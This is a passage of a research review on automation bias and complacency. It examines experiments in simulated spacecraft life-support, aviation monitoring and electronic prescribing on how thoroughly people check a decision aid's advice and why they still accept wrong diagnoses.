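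Manzey and colleagues tested this in the second of their 2012 experiments, in which they gave 88 engineering students the act-on-approval aid. After two practice sessions on separate days, the students completed an experimental session in one of four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses in one 30-minute block before the aid gave a false one, and the other two received twenty correct diagnoses over four blocks. In each pair, one group also received a false diagnosis at the start.

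The experimenters told participants to expect five blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end. They asked participants to rate their trust in the aid on a 10-point scale before each block and at the end. To avoid hinting at the experiment's purpose, they placed this question among 17 others about the aid and the simulation's subsystems.

Trust followed the aid's record closely in the two long groups. Among participants who had seen no failure, it rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the false diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting level. Participants who saw a failure at the start lost trust immediately, and five correct diagnoses did not restore it. Their ratings recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached those of the other group. Manzey and colleagues estimate that about twenty correct diagnoses were needed to make up for a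 single early failure.

The two long groups also differed significantly in how completely they checked (97.4% with an early failure, 92.0% without; F(1, 42) = 6.82, p < .02). The early failure reduced the share of skipped steps by about two-thirds, from 8.0% to 2.6%. The time participants took before ordering a repair did not differ significantly between the groups.

The table shows how many participants in each group followed the false diagnosis at the end.

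| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both lengths together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference between 20.4% and 4.5% was statistically significant (p < .03), but it depends on eleven people. An exact test, which is better suited to small numbers, gives a p-value just under .05 on the same counts. The rates are plausible because Bahner and colleagues had found a similar one, 21%, in one of their studies of people facing a first failure. The size of the benefit from an early failure is much less certain than its direction.

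The results only partly fit learned carelessness. As the account predicts, people checked more after a failure. But a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more likely to accept a false one. Six of 44 participants accepted the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and 5 of 44 did so after twenty. Among participants who had seen no failure, those with the longer run made fewer errors, though the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The completeness of checks also did not decline significantly from block to block, and it had held steady in the first experiment.

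The experiment shows the effect of one failure much more clearly than it shows carelessness building up. One possible reason is that participants had done most of their learning before the measurements began. The aid gave only correct diagnoses during practice, so participants may have already been somewhat careless by then, with little room to become more so. A few hours may also be too short for carelessness to build up.

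An operator who is not prone to carelessness might also check more after a failure, because seeing a false diagnosis gives them good reason to think such errors are more common than they had supposed. In the invented example, raising the estimate from 5% to 15% would be enough to make the control actions worthwhile.

But this explanation would predict that checking declined again as the aid went on being right, since trust recovered and the estimated chance of an error presumably fell. That should have happened whether operators were updating an estimate or relearning carelessness, yet checking stayed nearly complete. Perhaps the early failure taught participants how unpleasant a wrong repair is, and later correct diagnoses did not make them forget it. Or they may have settled into a routine of checking everything and seen no reason to change it. The trust ratings can't distinguish between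 these possibilities.

Alerts in prescribing software interrupt people far more often than a diagnostic aid fails, so they offer a different test. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (2020), Baysari, Zheng and colleagues asked 127 university students to enter 60 medication orders. An alert appeared for 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. All the students then entered 20 more orders and saw the same ten alerts. They were to override irrelevant alerts and cancel the order if an alert pointed to a real error.

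Students who had seen alerts at a low rate kept each new one open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds after a medium rate and 10.2 after a high rate. It made no difference whether most of the earlier alerts had been relevant. Baysari and colleagues suggest that students learned they didn't need to read the alerts, because they received no feedback and could always continue with the order by overriding. Consistent with this, the odds of a correct response were about 4.5 times higher when the student should have overridden the alert than when they should have cancelled the order.

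The shorter times may instead be due to practice. The high-frequency group had already seen about 48 alerts and the low-frequency group about six, so the high-frequency group may have become faster at finding the relevant line. Accuracy supports this explanation, since all three groups responded correctly to between 86% and 91% of the alerts. If the experienced students had stopped reading important information, they should have made more mistakes.

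A prescriber who dismisses a valid alert trusts the aid too little, whereas the usual problem is trusting it too much, as when an operator approves a false diagnosis. Both people save time by not investigating, and both may learn to skip the check again if no consequences follow. The experiment is therefore relevant to how people learn to check less, but it doesn't show that they become more willing to accept a machine's advice.

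### Attention that goes elsewhere

Operators may leave a check unfinished without deciding to, because something else needs their attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey build their model of complacency around this possibility, proposing that characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation interact to determine how much attention goes to the automated task. They report complacency in experts as well as novices and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. This suggests that not having learned the steps well is not the only reason people skip them.

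If competition for attention causes omissions, they should depend on how long the check takes, not on how much the operator values each step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reading takes 5 seconds and a control action 10. A check with two readings lasts 10 seconds, so the carbon dioxide entry, which is due every minute, has a one-in-six chance of falling within it. Adding two control actions lengthens the check to 30 seconds and raises the chance to one in two. An operator who turns to the entry and then forgets to resume the check will leave out the remaining steps, so longer checks would be less complete.

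Omissions in the computer's log would then cluster around the full minute and around the moments when the connection icon appeared. If operators were skipping control actions because of the time or effort they required, the omissions would be spread evenly over time.

The side-task results from the first 2012 experiment suggest a shift of attention rather than overload. Users of the act-on-approval aid improved at making the carbon dioxide entries on time as soon as they received it, while users of the other two aids improved more slowly. The act-on-approval group also reported the largest fall in workload. If people skipped steps because they had too much to do, this group should have checked the most completely, but it omitted the most control actions.

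These users may have spent the attention that the aid freed on the side task instead of on testing the diagnosis. The evidence for this is indirect because the experimenters measured side-task performance over the whole time a participant was dealing with a fault. The act-on-approval aid also controlled the subsystem during the 60-second repair, which gave its users more time for side-task entries after they had finished checking. Comparing the entries due before the repair order with those due after it would show whether users also gained time by checking less.

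Engineers have built parts of this account into software that predicts how operators respond when automation fails. The software is based on the NSEEV model (noticing, salience, expectancy, effort and value), which predicts that people notice an event more slowly when it is inconspicuous, unexpected or far from where they are looking, or when their workload is high. In a test with a simulated robotic arm, 36 highly trained participants handled failures worse when the automation did more of the work, and the model's predictions correlated with their performance at 0.97.

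That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from only three levels of automation, and three points can fairly easily fall close to a line. A related tool predicted how long people took to detect and repair faults in the life-support simulation, with and without an aid whose advice unexpectedly failed to appear. The correlations were 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair. These are tests of noticing that something has gone wrong. But when an aid displays a false diagnosis, the alarm has already alerted the operator to the fault, and what matters is whether the operator completes the check.

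### Interventions that operators no longer practise

Manzey and colleagues suggest that habit also led users of the act-on-approval aid to omit control actions that would have tested its diagnosis. The aid carried out the control actions after a repair order, so these users got used to not intervening, and the habit may have spread to the period before the order. Users of the other two aids still controlled the subsystem by hand after every fault, so intervening remained a normal part of their work.

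Only this explanation directly accounts for the pattern across the three aids. It predicts that users of the act-on-approval aid will keep taking readings, since nothing in their routine discourages it, and will fall behind the other groups only on faults that require control actions. The results matched this prediction, but Manzey and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing them, so the match is not an independent test.

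The last block of the first experiment, in which everyone returned to manual work, provides some support. The experimenters measured how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range during a fault. Users of the diagnosis-only and diagnosis-and-advice aids had improved considerably on this measure since the first block, while users of the act-on-approval aid had become slightly worse (F(1, 38) = 4.46, p < .05). The groups did not differ in the same way in diagnosing faults. The people who had stopped intervening therefore seem to have fallen behind specifically in manual control.

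A loss of skill would also affect whether a step seems worth the time. An operator who is out of practice takes longer to choose the right intervention and is more likely to get it wrong, so a control action that used to take 5 seconds might now take 10. The operator could then skip it to save time, even though it takes longer only because of the lack of practice. To separate the effect of lost skill from the choice to save time, experimenters could have half the users of an act-on-approval aid carry out some interventions by hand between faults. If omissions fell in that group, the experimenters could then test whether its members had become faster at control actions or just more inclined to use them.

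The second 2012 experiment shows that the habit, if it exists, is not hard to break. All its participants used the act-on-approval aid, and none had to intervene after approving a correct repair. Those who had seen an early failure still completed 97.4% of the necessary steps. They can't have been leaving out many of the control actions unless very few of their faults required any.

### Economy or neglect

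Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers used the word complacency. An operator can monitor well and still miss a failure. If a source of information almost never shows anything unusual, the best policy is to look at it rarely, and someone who follows that policy will occasionally miss something. Researchers therefore need to compare an operator's monitoring with the best policy before calling the operator complacent.

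In the invented example, an operator who weighs every step correctly still accepts 15 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000. Catching them would take 965 pairs of control actions, which would use 9,650 seconds to save 3,000. An investigator who saw only the 15 wrong repairs might call the operator careless.

In the benchmark that Manzey and colleagues adapted from this idea, a necessary step stays necessary however long it takes and however rarely the aid is wrong. Their scores therefore show that checks were incomplete, but not that they were worse than they should have been. However, participants had instructions to check every diagnosis, so someone who skipped a step may have used their time sensibly and still not have done what they agreed to do.

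Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose loss goes into the formula. Participants received a fixed fee, so a wrong repair meant some extra work for them and perhaps some embarrassment. In a real capsule or plant, the operator might lose a few minutes while the organisation or the public lost far more. If the loss is 200 for the operator and 1,000 for everyone affected, the operator in the example has no reason to carry out the control actions, even though they are worthwhile for the group as a whole.

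*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to provide the kind of benchmark that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and works out the best strategy. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but people who had worked with constantly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way than others did. If the model's costs are right, this suggests that these people departed from the best strategy in that simulation.

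No comparable calculation exists for the readings and control actions in the 2012 experiments, but some of the results bear on the question. Participants were selective about which readings they dropped, which supports economy as the explanation, since people who had just stopped caring would probably have dropped the necessary ones too. The case is weaker for the control actions, because the three groups faced the same faults and the same chance of error, and economy alone doesn't clearly explain why one group skipped more of these actions.

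A more direct test would vary the stakes from fault to fault. Experimenters could announce with some alarms that a wrong repair would cost the participant €5, and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Participants who had been skipping the control actions to save effort should carry them out for those faults and keep skipping them for the others. The announcement should make less difference if they had been skipping them out of habit or because other tasks made them lose track of the check. It might still make some difference, since a warning about money also attracts attention.

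Experimenters could deal with that problem by holding the stakes constant and varying how much the control actions reveal. For some faults, the readings would already rule out almost every alternative, and for others they would leave two diagnoses about equally likely. The control actions would be the same and take the same time in both cases. An operator who skips them to save effort would do so mainly when the readings had nearly settled the question, whereas one with a habit of not intervening would skip them in both cases.

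## Why a completed check can still miss the error

Skipped steps explain only some of the wrong repairs in the life-support experiments. In the first 2012 experiment, most participants who followed the aid's false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

### The first false diagnosis

The aid made its only error with the extra fault at the end of Block 4. Manzey and colleagues found that 6 of the 14 participants with the diagnosis-only aid followed the wrong advice (42.9%), as did 7 of 14 with the diagnosis-and-advice aid (50%) and 5 of 14 with the act-on-approval aid (35.7%). These differences of one or two people were not significant. They also don't match the earlier differences in checking, since users of the act-on-approval aid had omitted the most control actions but made the fewest commission errors.

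Of the 14 unaided participants, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the evidence was clear enough for people with this training. Of the 42 aided participants, 18 followed the false diagnosis. An exact test comparing the two groups' errors gives a p-value of about .02. The false diagnosis apparently made participants much worse at identifying a fault that most of them could have found alone.

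*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a similar gap among pilots in a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who had this checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who had a traditional checklist.

The aid in the life-support experiment still prevented more wrong repairs than it caused. Over Blocks 2 to 4, including the fault with the false diagnosis, participants averaged about 1.7 wrong first repair orders without an aid and 0.4 with one. But nearly all the aided participants' mistakes occurred on the one fault that the aid misdiagnosed.

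### Opening a reading without taking it in

Eleven of the 18 participants who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, and the other 7 had left the check incomplete. Participants who rejected the diagnosis had not done a significantly more complete check than those who followed it.

By contrast, in the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 74% of participants followed a false diagnosis, and 80% of those had checked incompletely. The participants who caught the error had also been more thorough beforehand, opening 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who missed it.

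In the first 2012 experiment, 11 participants checked completely and still made the wrong repair. Even if all 24 participants who rejected the diagnosis also checked completely, 11 of 35 complete checks failed, so the failure rate was at least 31%.

The time participants spent on each reading suggests why a completed check can still miss the error. While the aid was right, participants who later caught its error and those who missed it spent about equally long on each reading. When the diagnosis was false, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. The difference was significant (F(1, 35) = 12.13, p < .01).

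Manzey and colleagues conclude that the participants who missed the error kept checking as they had learned in training but no longer paid attention to what they opened. They call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

An operator who noticed a contradiction and dismissed it would probably have paused at least briefly, so the steady pace is evidence against deliberate dismissal as the main cause. Manzey and colleagues also think participants are unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because they were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. The unaided group's success supports this view.

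The results do not show that looking longer would have helped, since people may look longer at a value because they have already noticed that it is surprising. Participants who rejected the diagnosis also had to find the real fault before sending a repair order. If the experimenters measured all the time up to that order, some of the extra seconds may have gone into finding the fault. It is harder to explain in this way why participants who missed the error kept the same pace.

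The click log also does not show where participants looked. Someone could have opened a reading and then looked at the carbon dioxide field. An eye tracker would help, but it would not show whether the participant took in the value. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, point out that pilots can have their eyes on a display while listening to a radio message or thinking about a holiday. They cite the crash of Spanair flight 5022 as a case in which a visual check of the flaps before take-off did not reveal the wrong setting.

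Mumaw and Billman also describe a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, who put a simulated Boeing 747-400 into a mode in which it would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked directly at the indicator for the wrong mode and did nothing. Their eye movements cannot show whether they failed to notice what it showed or noticed without understanding what it meant for the descent.

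### What participants could recall

Manzey and colleagues designed their second experiment partly to find out whether participants had taken in the readings they opened. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant followed or rejected the final false diagnosis, before a failed repair could reveal a mistake. The experimenters then asked which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

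Reichenbach and colleagues sorted the errors by cause in their first report of this experiment. Of the eleven participants who followed the false diagnosis, six had checked incompletely. The other five had opened everything necessary, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

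Mumaw and Billman warn that questions asked after the event test memory as well as awareness, but ordinary forgetting probably does not explain these results. Of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 (about 5%) could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. If people who followed the diagnosis forgot at the same rate, it is very unlikely that four out of five would forget. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because people who reject a diagnosis have to think about the contradictory reading to find the real fault, which makes them more likely to remember it.

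The three participants who misreported the nitrogen flow may have misread it because they expected a normal value, or they may have taken in no value and later assumed that it fitted the diagnosis. Either way, they seem to have approved the repair without realising that a reading contradicted it. To test participants closer to the moment of the error, experimenters could hide a reading during the check and ask for its value, a method that Mumaw and Billman describe. But the question might make participants pay more attention to later readings.

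### Following the aid despite the evidence

Much like Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people fail to consult the evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they attend to it but follow the aid anyway. The one participant who knew about the contradiction showed the strong form. The four who could not report their readings fit neither definition well, because they opened the evidence but apparently registered nothing they could have weighed against the aid's diagnosis.

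Strong automation bias may be easier to detect when people form their own judgement before they see the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without help from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Adopting the recommendation improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in 38.

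The experts presumably knew that the system disagreed with them, but changing their minds did not necessarily show bias. Someone who is unsure of an estimate and knows that the system usually does well can have good reason to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that users trust a system too much when they trust it more than its actual performance warrants, however confident or unsure they feel. By that standard, the experts may have deferred slightly too readily, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

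Deferring to the aid would be harder to defend in the life-support simulation, where the readings clearly contradicted it. But only one participant is known to have deferred in this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about why people do it.

### Checking after a night without sleep

Fatigue might lead people to skip steps or to look at readings without taking them in. The same laboratory tested its effects on 32 engineering students, half with the diagnosis-only aid and half with the act-on-approval aid. Each student completed two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students started with the night session. The aid gave its only false diagnosis near the end of the second session, so 16 students encountered it during the day and 16 at night.

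At night, the students rated themselves as much sleepier and reacted more slowly on a vigilance test, averaging 309 milliseconds compared with 293 by day. Yet they carried out 97% of the necessary checks at night and 92% by day, and took longer before ordering a repair at night (22.7 seconds against 19.6). Only 1 of 16 followed the false diagnosis at night, compared with 7 of 16 by day. The type of aid made no significant difference to any of these results.

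This counts against the simple explanation that people leave checks unfinished because they are too tired. The experimenters suggest that the students compensated for their sleepiness by taking more care with the main task. The students rated their effort higher at night and became slower to click on the connection icon as the session went on, so they may have diverted attention from the side task. They may also have checked more to stay awake.

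Students who have agreed to stay up all night for an experiment may be especially keen to show that they can cope. An operator who is tired after months of night shifts, or whose other tasks leave no attention to spare, might behave differently. The experimenters suggest that the extra checking may occur mainly when the overall workload is fairly low.

The difference in errors depends on only eight people, and an exact test gives a p-value of about .04. More complete checking may not explain the whole difference. Completeness rose by 5 percentage points, while the share of students who followed the false diagnosis fell by more than 37 points. The rise could have come mainly from students who would otherwise have missed the error, but the students may also have read more attentively at night, which a log of clicks would not show.

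Incomplete checking explains more of the daytime errors than of the errors in the first 2012 experiment. The seven students who followed the false diagnosis during the day had opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less thoroughly as the session went on, whereas the nine remained thorough. At most four of the seven can have completed the check, since five complete checks would have put their average above 71%.

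### What completeness says about safety

The share of errors that followed an incomplete check varies considerably between experiments. The ranges in the last row are calculated from the average of 61.5%.

| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Of these, checked incompletely | Of these, checked completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 experiment | 74% | 80% | 20% |
| First 2012 experiment, aided groups | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
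| Second 2012 experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |
| Sleep-loss experiment, by day | 7 of 16 | 3 to 7 | 0 to 4 |

An operator can accept a wrong diagnosis by skipping the step that would expose it, by taking that step without registering the result, or by registering the result and following the aid anyway. If *s* is the chance of skipping the step, *u* the chance of not registering its result, and *d* the chance of discounting a result that the operator has registered, then:

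chance of accepting the wrong diagnosis = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *u*) × *d*

In an invented example where *s* is 10%, *u* is 20% and *d* is 2%, the operator accepts about 29% of wrong diagnoses. An operator who never skipped the step would still accept nearly 22%. One who skipped it just as often but registered every result would accept about 12%.

The 2012 experiments allow a similar estimate. If every participant had completed the check, at least 31% of aided participants in the first experiment would still have followed the false diagnosis, instead of the actual 43%, and at least 6% in the second, instead of 12.5%. This assumes that participants who skipped steps would have read the results no better than the others. More complete checking could therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of the errors in the first experiment and about half in the second.

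A completeness score at best measures how many steps someone skipped, and it treats all steps as equally important. But a single contradictory reading can be enough to reject a diagnosis, so an operator who completes half the steps may catch an error that another misses after completing three-quarters. The average completeness score of 93.5% for correct diagnoses in the first experiment shows that participants usually opened the readings that could have exposed an error, but not that they would have recognised one.

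None of these experiments directly shows how the complexity of a check affects the rate of commission errors, because each error rate comes from a false diagnosis of a single fault, with no comparison between simple and complex checks. Comparing the rates across experiments would not isolate the effect of complexity, because the experiments also differed in training, aids and participants' experience of earlier failures.

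A direct test would give each participant one false diagnosis and vary the complexity of the fault between participants. Because people check more completely after their first false diagnosis, each person could be tested only once, and experimenters would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 40%, they would need about 80 people at each level of complexity, or 240 for the three levels of the 2012 experiment. They should also test recall, since a longer check might make people more likely to misread a result as well as to skip a step.

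## Whether complexity has the same effect in monitoring and medicine

Researchers in aviation and medicine have compared people's errors at different levels of complexity, which the life-support experiments did not do. Their results conflict, partly because they increased complexity in different ways. Some made a display harder to read, some gave people more information to consider, and others chose harder cases.

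### Watching a display for failures

People who monitor automation must decide for themselves when to look. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people did this poorly when the automation's reliability stayed constant. After about 20 minutes, they detected substantially fewer failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Many researchers came to believe that people over-rely on automation only when several tasks compete for their attention.

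In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) kept the competing tasks and varied how demanding the displays were to monitor. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The easier displays were gauges with the critical region marked on the dial. The harder ones showed raw numbers, and participants had to remember the critical values for four types of parameter.

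Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports that participants monitored the more demanding displays less well. They also got worse as they gained experience with a highly reliable system, and their performance on the demanding displays kept declining.

This looks like the life-support result with an effect on errors as well, but the displays differ in more than complexity. Judging a raw number takes more steps than judging a marked gauge, since the observer has to read the value, recall the limit for that parameter and compare the two. A failure may also be easier to notice on the gauge. Someone busy flying may notice a needle in a marked region without really looking for it, whereas they have to read a number to learn anything from it. They may also read the number and misremember the limit. A detection rate does not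 separate people who looked too rarely from people who looked and misjudged, and only those who looked too rarely checked incompletely.

People would probably miss more failures on the harder display even without automation. Suppose they missed 5% of failures on the gauges and 20% on the numbers without automation, and 25% and 40% with it. They would miss more on the numbers either way, but automation would have raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points on both displays. To show that a demanding display makes people rely more on automation, experimenters would need to test both displays with and without automation.

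Experience also had a different effect in the life-support simulation, where participants' checks stayed about equally complete over three blocks. This may be because an alarm prompted every check there. Bailey and Scerbo's participants had no such prompt, so they could gradually look less often without ever deciding to skip a check.

### Comparing tasks across studies

Lyell and Coiera questioned whether automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. They searched for studies published between 1983 and 2015 and found 890 papers, of which 40 met their criteria, only six of them in health care. They included studies in which people made errors while working with automation but could have verified it and done the task by hand. They grouped the tasks, noted whether participants had to do several at once, and rated each task for verification complexity.

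Automation bias did occur in single tasks, but these were typically diagnostic tasks with high verification complexity, not monitoring tasks. The reviewers think bias depends on the cognitive load of the decision, and that the complexity of verifying several simultaneous tasks seems to add up. If so, people could monitor one gauge well but might not do so while also flying, and a single difficult diagnosis could demand as much as several easy tasks. This would explain the efficient monitoring that Parasuraman and colleagues observed, with no special role for multitasking.

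In the life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues could count readings and control actions because all the faults occurred in one simulated system. Reviewers comparing an aircraft display with a heart tracing have no common unit to count, so they have to judge how demanding each check is. The reviewers rated the tasks after the results had been published, and knowing which tasks had produced bias could have influenced their ratings.

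Even if the ratings were perfect, the comparison could not isolate the effect of verification complexity. The complex tasks were mostly diagnoses and the simple ones mostly monitoring, so the two groups also differed in how the automation presented its output and in the kind of error people could make. Pilots, students and doctors also have different skills, and the aids they used were not equally reliable. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

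Lyell and Coiera may also have left out complex tasks that people handled well, because they chose studies in which automated assistance resulted in errors. Few of these studies tested automation bias statistically against an unaided condition, so some of the apparent bias in complex tasks may be errors that people would have made without automation. Lyell and Coiera therefore describe an association, and an experiment is still needed to test whether complexity causes the bias.

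### Prescribing with more information

Lyell, Coiera and five colleagues ran such an experiment. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each patient had a brief history and a list of requested medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The low-complexity scenarios had six pieces of information (three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result), and the high-complexity scenarios had 17 (eight medicines and nine other facts).

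Each student worked under three conditions: without alerts, with correct alerts and with incorrect alerts. When the alerts were incorrect, the software failed to warn about the unsafe medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. A student could therefore make an omission error by prescribing the unsafe medicine, a commission error by leaving out the safe one, or both. The experimenters told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check the alerts in the built-in drug reference.

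The table shows the percentage of students who made each error.

| Error and type of alert | 6 pieces of information | 17 pieces of information |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine, no alerts | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine, correct alerts | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine, incorrect alerts | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine, no alerts | 3.3% | 12.5% |
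| Left out the safe medicine, correct alerts | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine, incorrect alerts | 69.2% | 64.2% |

Incorrect alerts greatly increased both kinds of error at both levels of complexity (p < .0001 in each case). Students with incorrect alerts made slightly fewer errors when they had more information, but neither the 4.2-point difference in omission errors (p = .46) nor the 5-point difference in commission errors (p = .35) was significant.

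The experimenters suggest that their two levels of complexity were too similar, because students working without alerts missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines at both levels. If the longer scenarios had been harder, these students should have missed more in them.

The unaided results only partly support this explanation. Without alerts, students left out the safe medicine significantly more often in the longer scenarios (12.5% against 3.3%, p = .007), so the extra information did affect their decisions. False alerts raised commission errors above the unaided rate by 65.8 percentage points in the short scenarios and 51.7 in the long ones. If the bias is measured by this increase, it was, if anything, smaller when there was more information, though the experimenters do not report a test of the difference.

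The researchers chose the number of students to detect effects of 25 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller effect of complexity. A rough calculation from the published counts and p-values suggests that the true change in either error rate lies between a fall of about 15 points and a rise of about 7. A large increase in errors is therefore unlikely in this task, but a small one is possible.

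### Whether the checks were longer

The null result may also have a simpler cause, at least for the false alerts. Each alert identified a medicine and described the problem. To check it, a student had to open the page for that medicine and see whether it listed the problem and whether the problem applied to the patient. Five extra medicines elsewhere on the list would not add much to this check, so the verification complexity of the alert hardly changed even though the scenario had become more complex.

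A better test would keep the patient and medicines the same and change only what the student must do to check the alert. In one version, a single line in the drug reference would show that the alert was wrong. In another, the student would have to find a kidney test result, calculate a maximum dose and compare it with the prescription. If longer checks make people accept more wrong advice, the second version should produce more commission errors.

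This explanation does not work for the unsafe medicine, because no alert told students where to look. They could be sure of finding it only by checking every medicine against the other medicines and the facts about the patient. A short scenario has 12 possible conflicts (3 between two medicines and 9 between a medicine and a fact about the patient), while a long one has 100 (28 and 72). Students can dismiss many of these at a glance, but a complete check is clearly longer in a long scenario. Yet they missed the unsafe medicine about as often in the long scenarios as in the short ones.

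Even the short scenarios may have been demanding enough for most students to rely on the alerts. Lyell and colleagues later proposed that both levels of complexity had exceeded the threshold at which automation bias appears. In the short scenarios, 79.2% of students missed the unsafe medicine, so the rate also had limited room to rise. An experiment could test the threshold idea by adding a much easier condition, such as a patient with one medicine and one allergy.

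The same experiment tested whether interruptions increase errors. In some low-complexity scenarios, a second task appeared while students were viewing drug information. They had to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose before they could continue. If people leave checks unfinished because another task makes them lose their place, the interruption should have increased errors. But with incorrect alerts, omission errors were almost unchanged and commission errors were 9.7 points lower (p = .08).

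The experimenters point out that partly completed orders stayed on the screen, which would have helped students resume them. Operators in the life-support simulation had less help, because each reading disappeared after ten seconds. The prescribing result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that competing tasks caused the operators' omissions.

### What the students looked up

Error rates do not measure how much people checked. In 2019, Lyell and colleagues analysed the log of drug-reference use from the same experiment, leaving out the interrupted scenarios. The table shows how many students opened the page that could have exposed the relevant error.

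| Page and type of alert | 6 pieces of information | 17 pieces of information |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe medicine, no alerts | 51.7% | 42.5% |
| Unsafe medicine, correct alerts | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Unsafe medicine, incorrect alerts | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Safe medicine with a false alert | 53.4% | 44.1% |

None of the differences between the two levels was significant, although the difference without alerts came fairly close (p = .07). In three of the four comparisons, the share of students who opened the page was 4 to 9 points lower in the longer scenarios. In the life-support experiment, completeness fell by 6.5 points from the simplest checks to the most complex, so the prescribing data are compatible with an effect of similar size.

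The alerts mattered much more than the amount of information. Without alerts, about 47% of students opened the page for the unsafe medicine, compared with 15% when the alert pointed to a different medicine. About half of the students given a false alert opened the page for the medicine it flagged, so they had not stopped checking altogether, but the wrong alert seems to have determined what they checked.

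Students who looked up the relevant medicine made fewer errors. Of those who opened the page for the medicine with a false alert, 45.9% still left it out, compared with 82.8% of those who did not open it. In the incorrect condition, 45.9% of students who opened the page for the unsafe medicine still prescribed it. The experimenters had made sure the pages contained clear and sufficient information.

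Lyell and colleagues compare these failures with the looking-but-not-seeing effect in the life-support experiments. The comparison is reasonable, but a page about a medicine contains much more information than a valve reading. A student could read most of the page attentively and miss the relevant line, or find the line and not realise that it applied to the patient.

### Time spent on each medicine

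Complexity had a clearer effect on the share of their time that students spent reading the drug reference. In scenarios where they used it at all, they spent 33.6% of their time on it when there were six pieces of information and 19.5% when there were 17 (F(1, 302) = 105.4, p < .001). They took longer overall in the scenarios with 17 pieces, with a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds.

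Multiplying these figures gives about 55 seconds of reading in a short scenario and 63 seconds in a long one. The time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to 8. These are rough estimates, because the medians cover all scenarios, while the percentages cover only those in which students opened the reference. They suggest the same pattern as in the life-support experiment, where operators did more work on the more complex checks but completed a smaller share of them.

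However, viewing time is a weaker measure than completeness because the prescribing scenarios have no list of necessary steps. A student who knew six of eight medicines well might need to look up only two. The smaller share of time could then mean that students sensibly looked up only what they needed, much as operators in the life-support simulation stopped opening readings they did not need. It could also mean that students ran out of patience and read the later pages more quickly.

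The reduced checking extended beyond a few careless students. Eleven students never opened the reference, but they accounted for only about a quarter of the scenarios in which a student did not open it. Thirty-four students opened at least one page in every scenario, and the rest used the reference for only some patients.

### Lower mental effort among those who missed errors

In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analysed how mentally demanding the students had found the same scenarios. The students found the high-complexity ones significantly more demanding, which is further evidence that the manipulation of complexity was not simply too weak. Higher complexity also reduced the share of time spent on checking, but it did not increase the errors that incorrect alerts caused.

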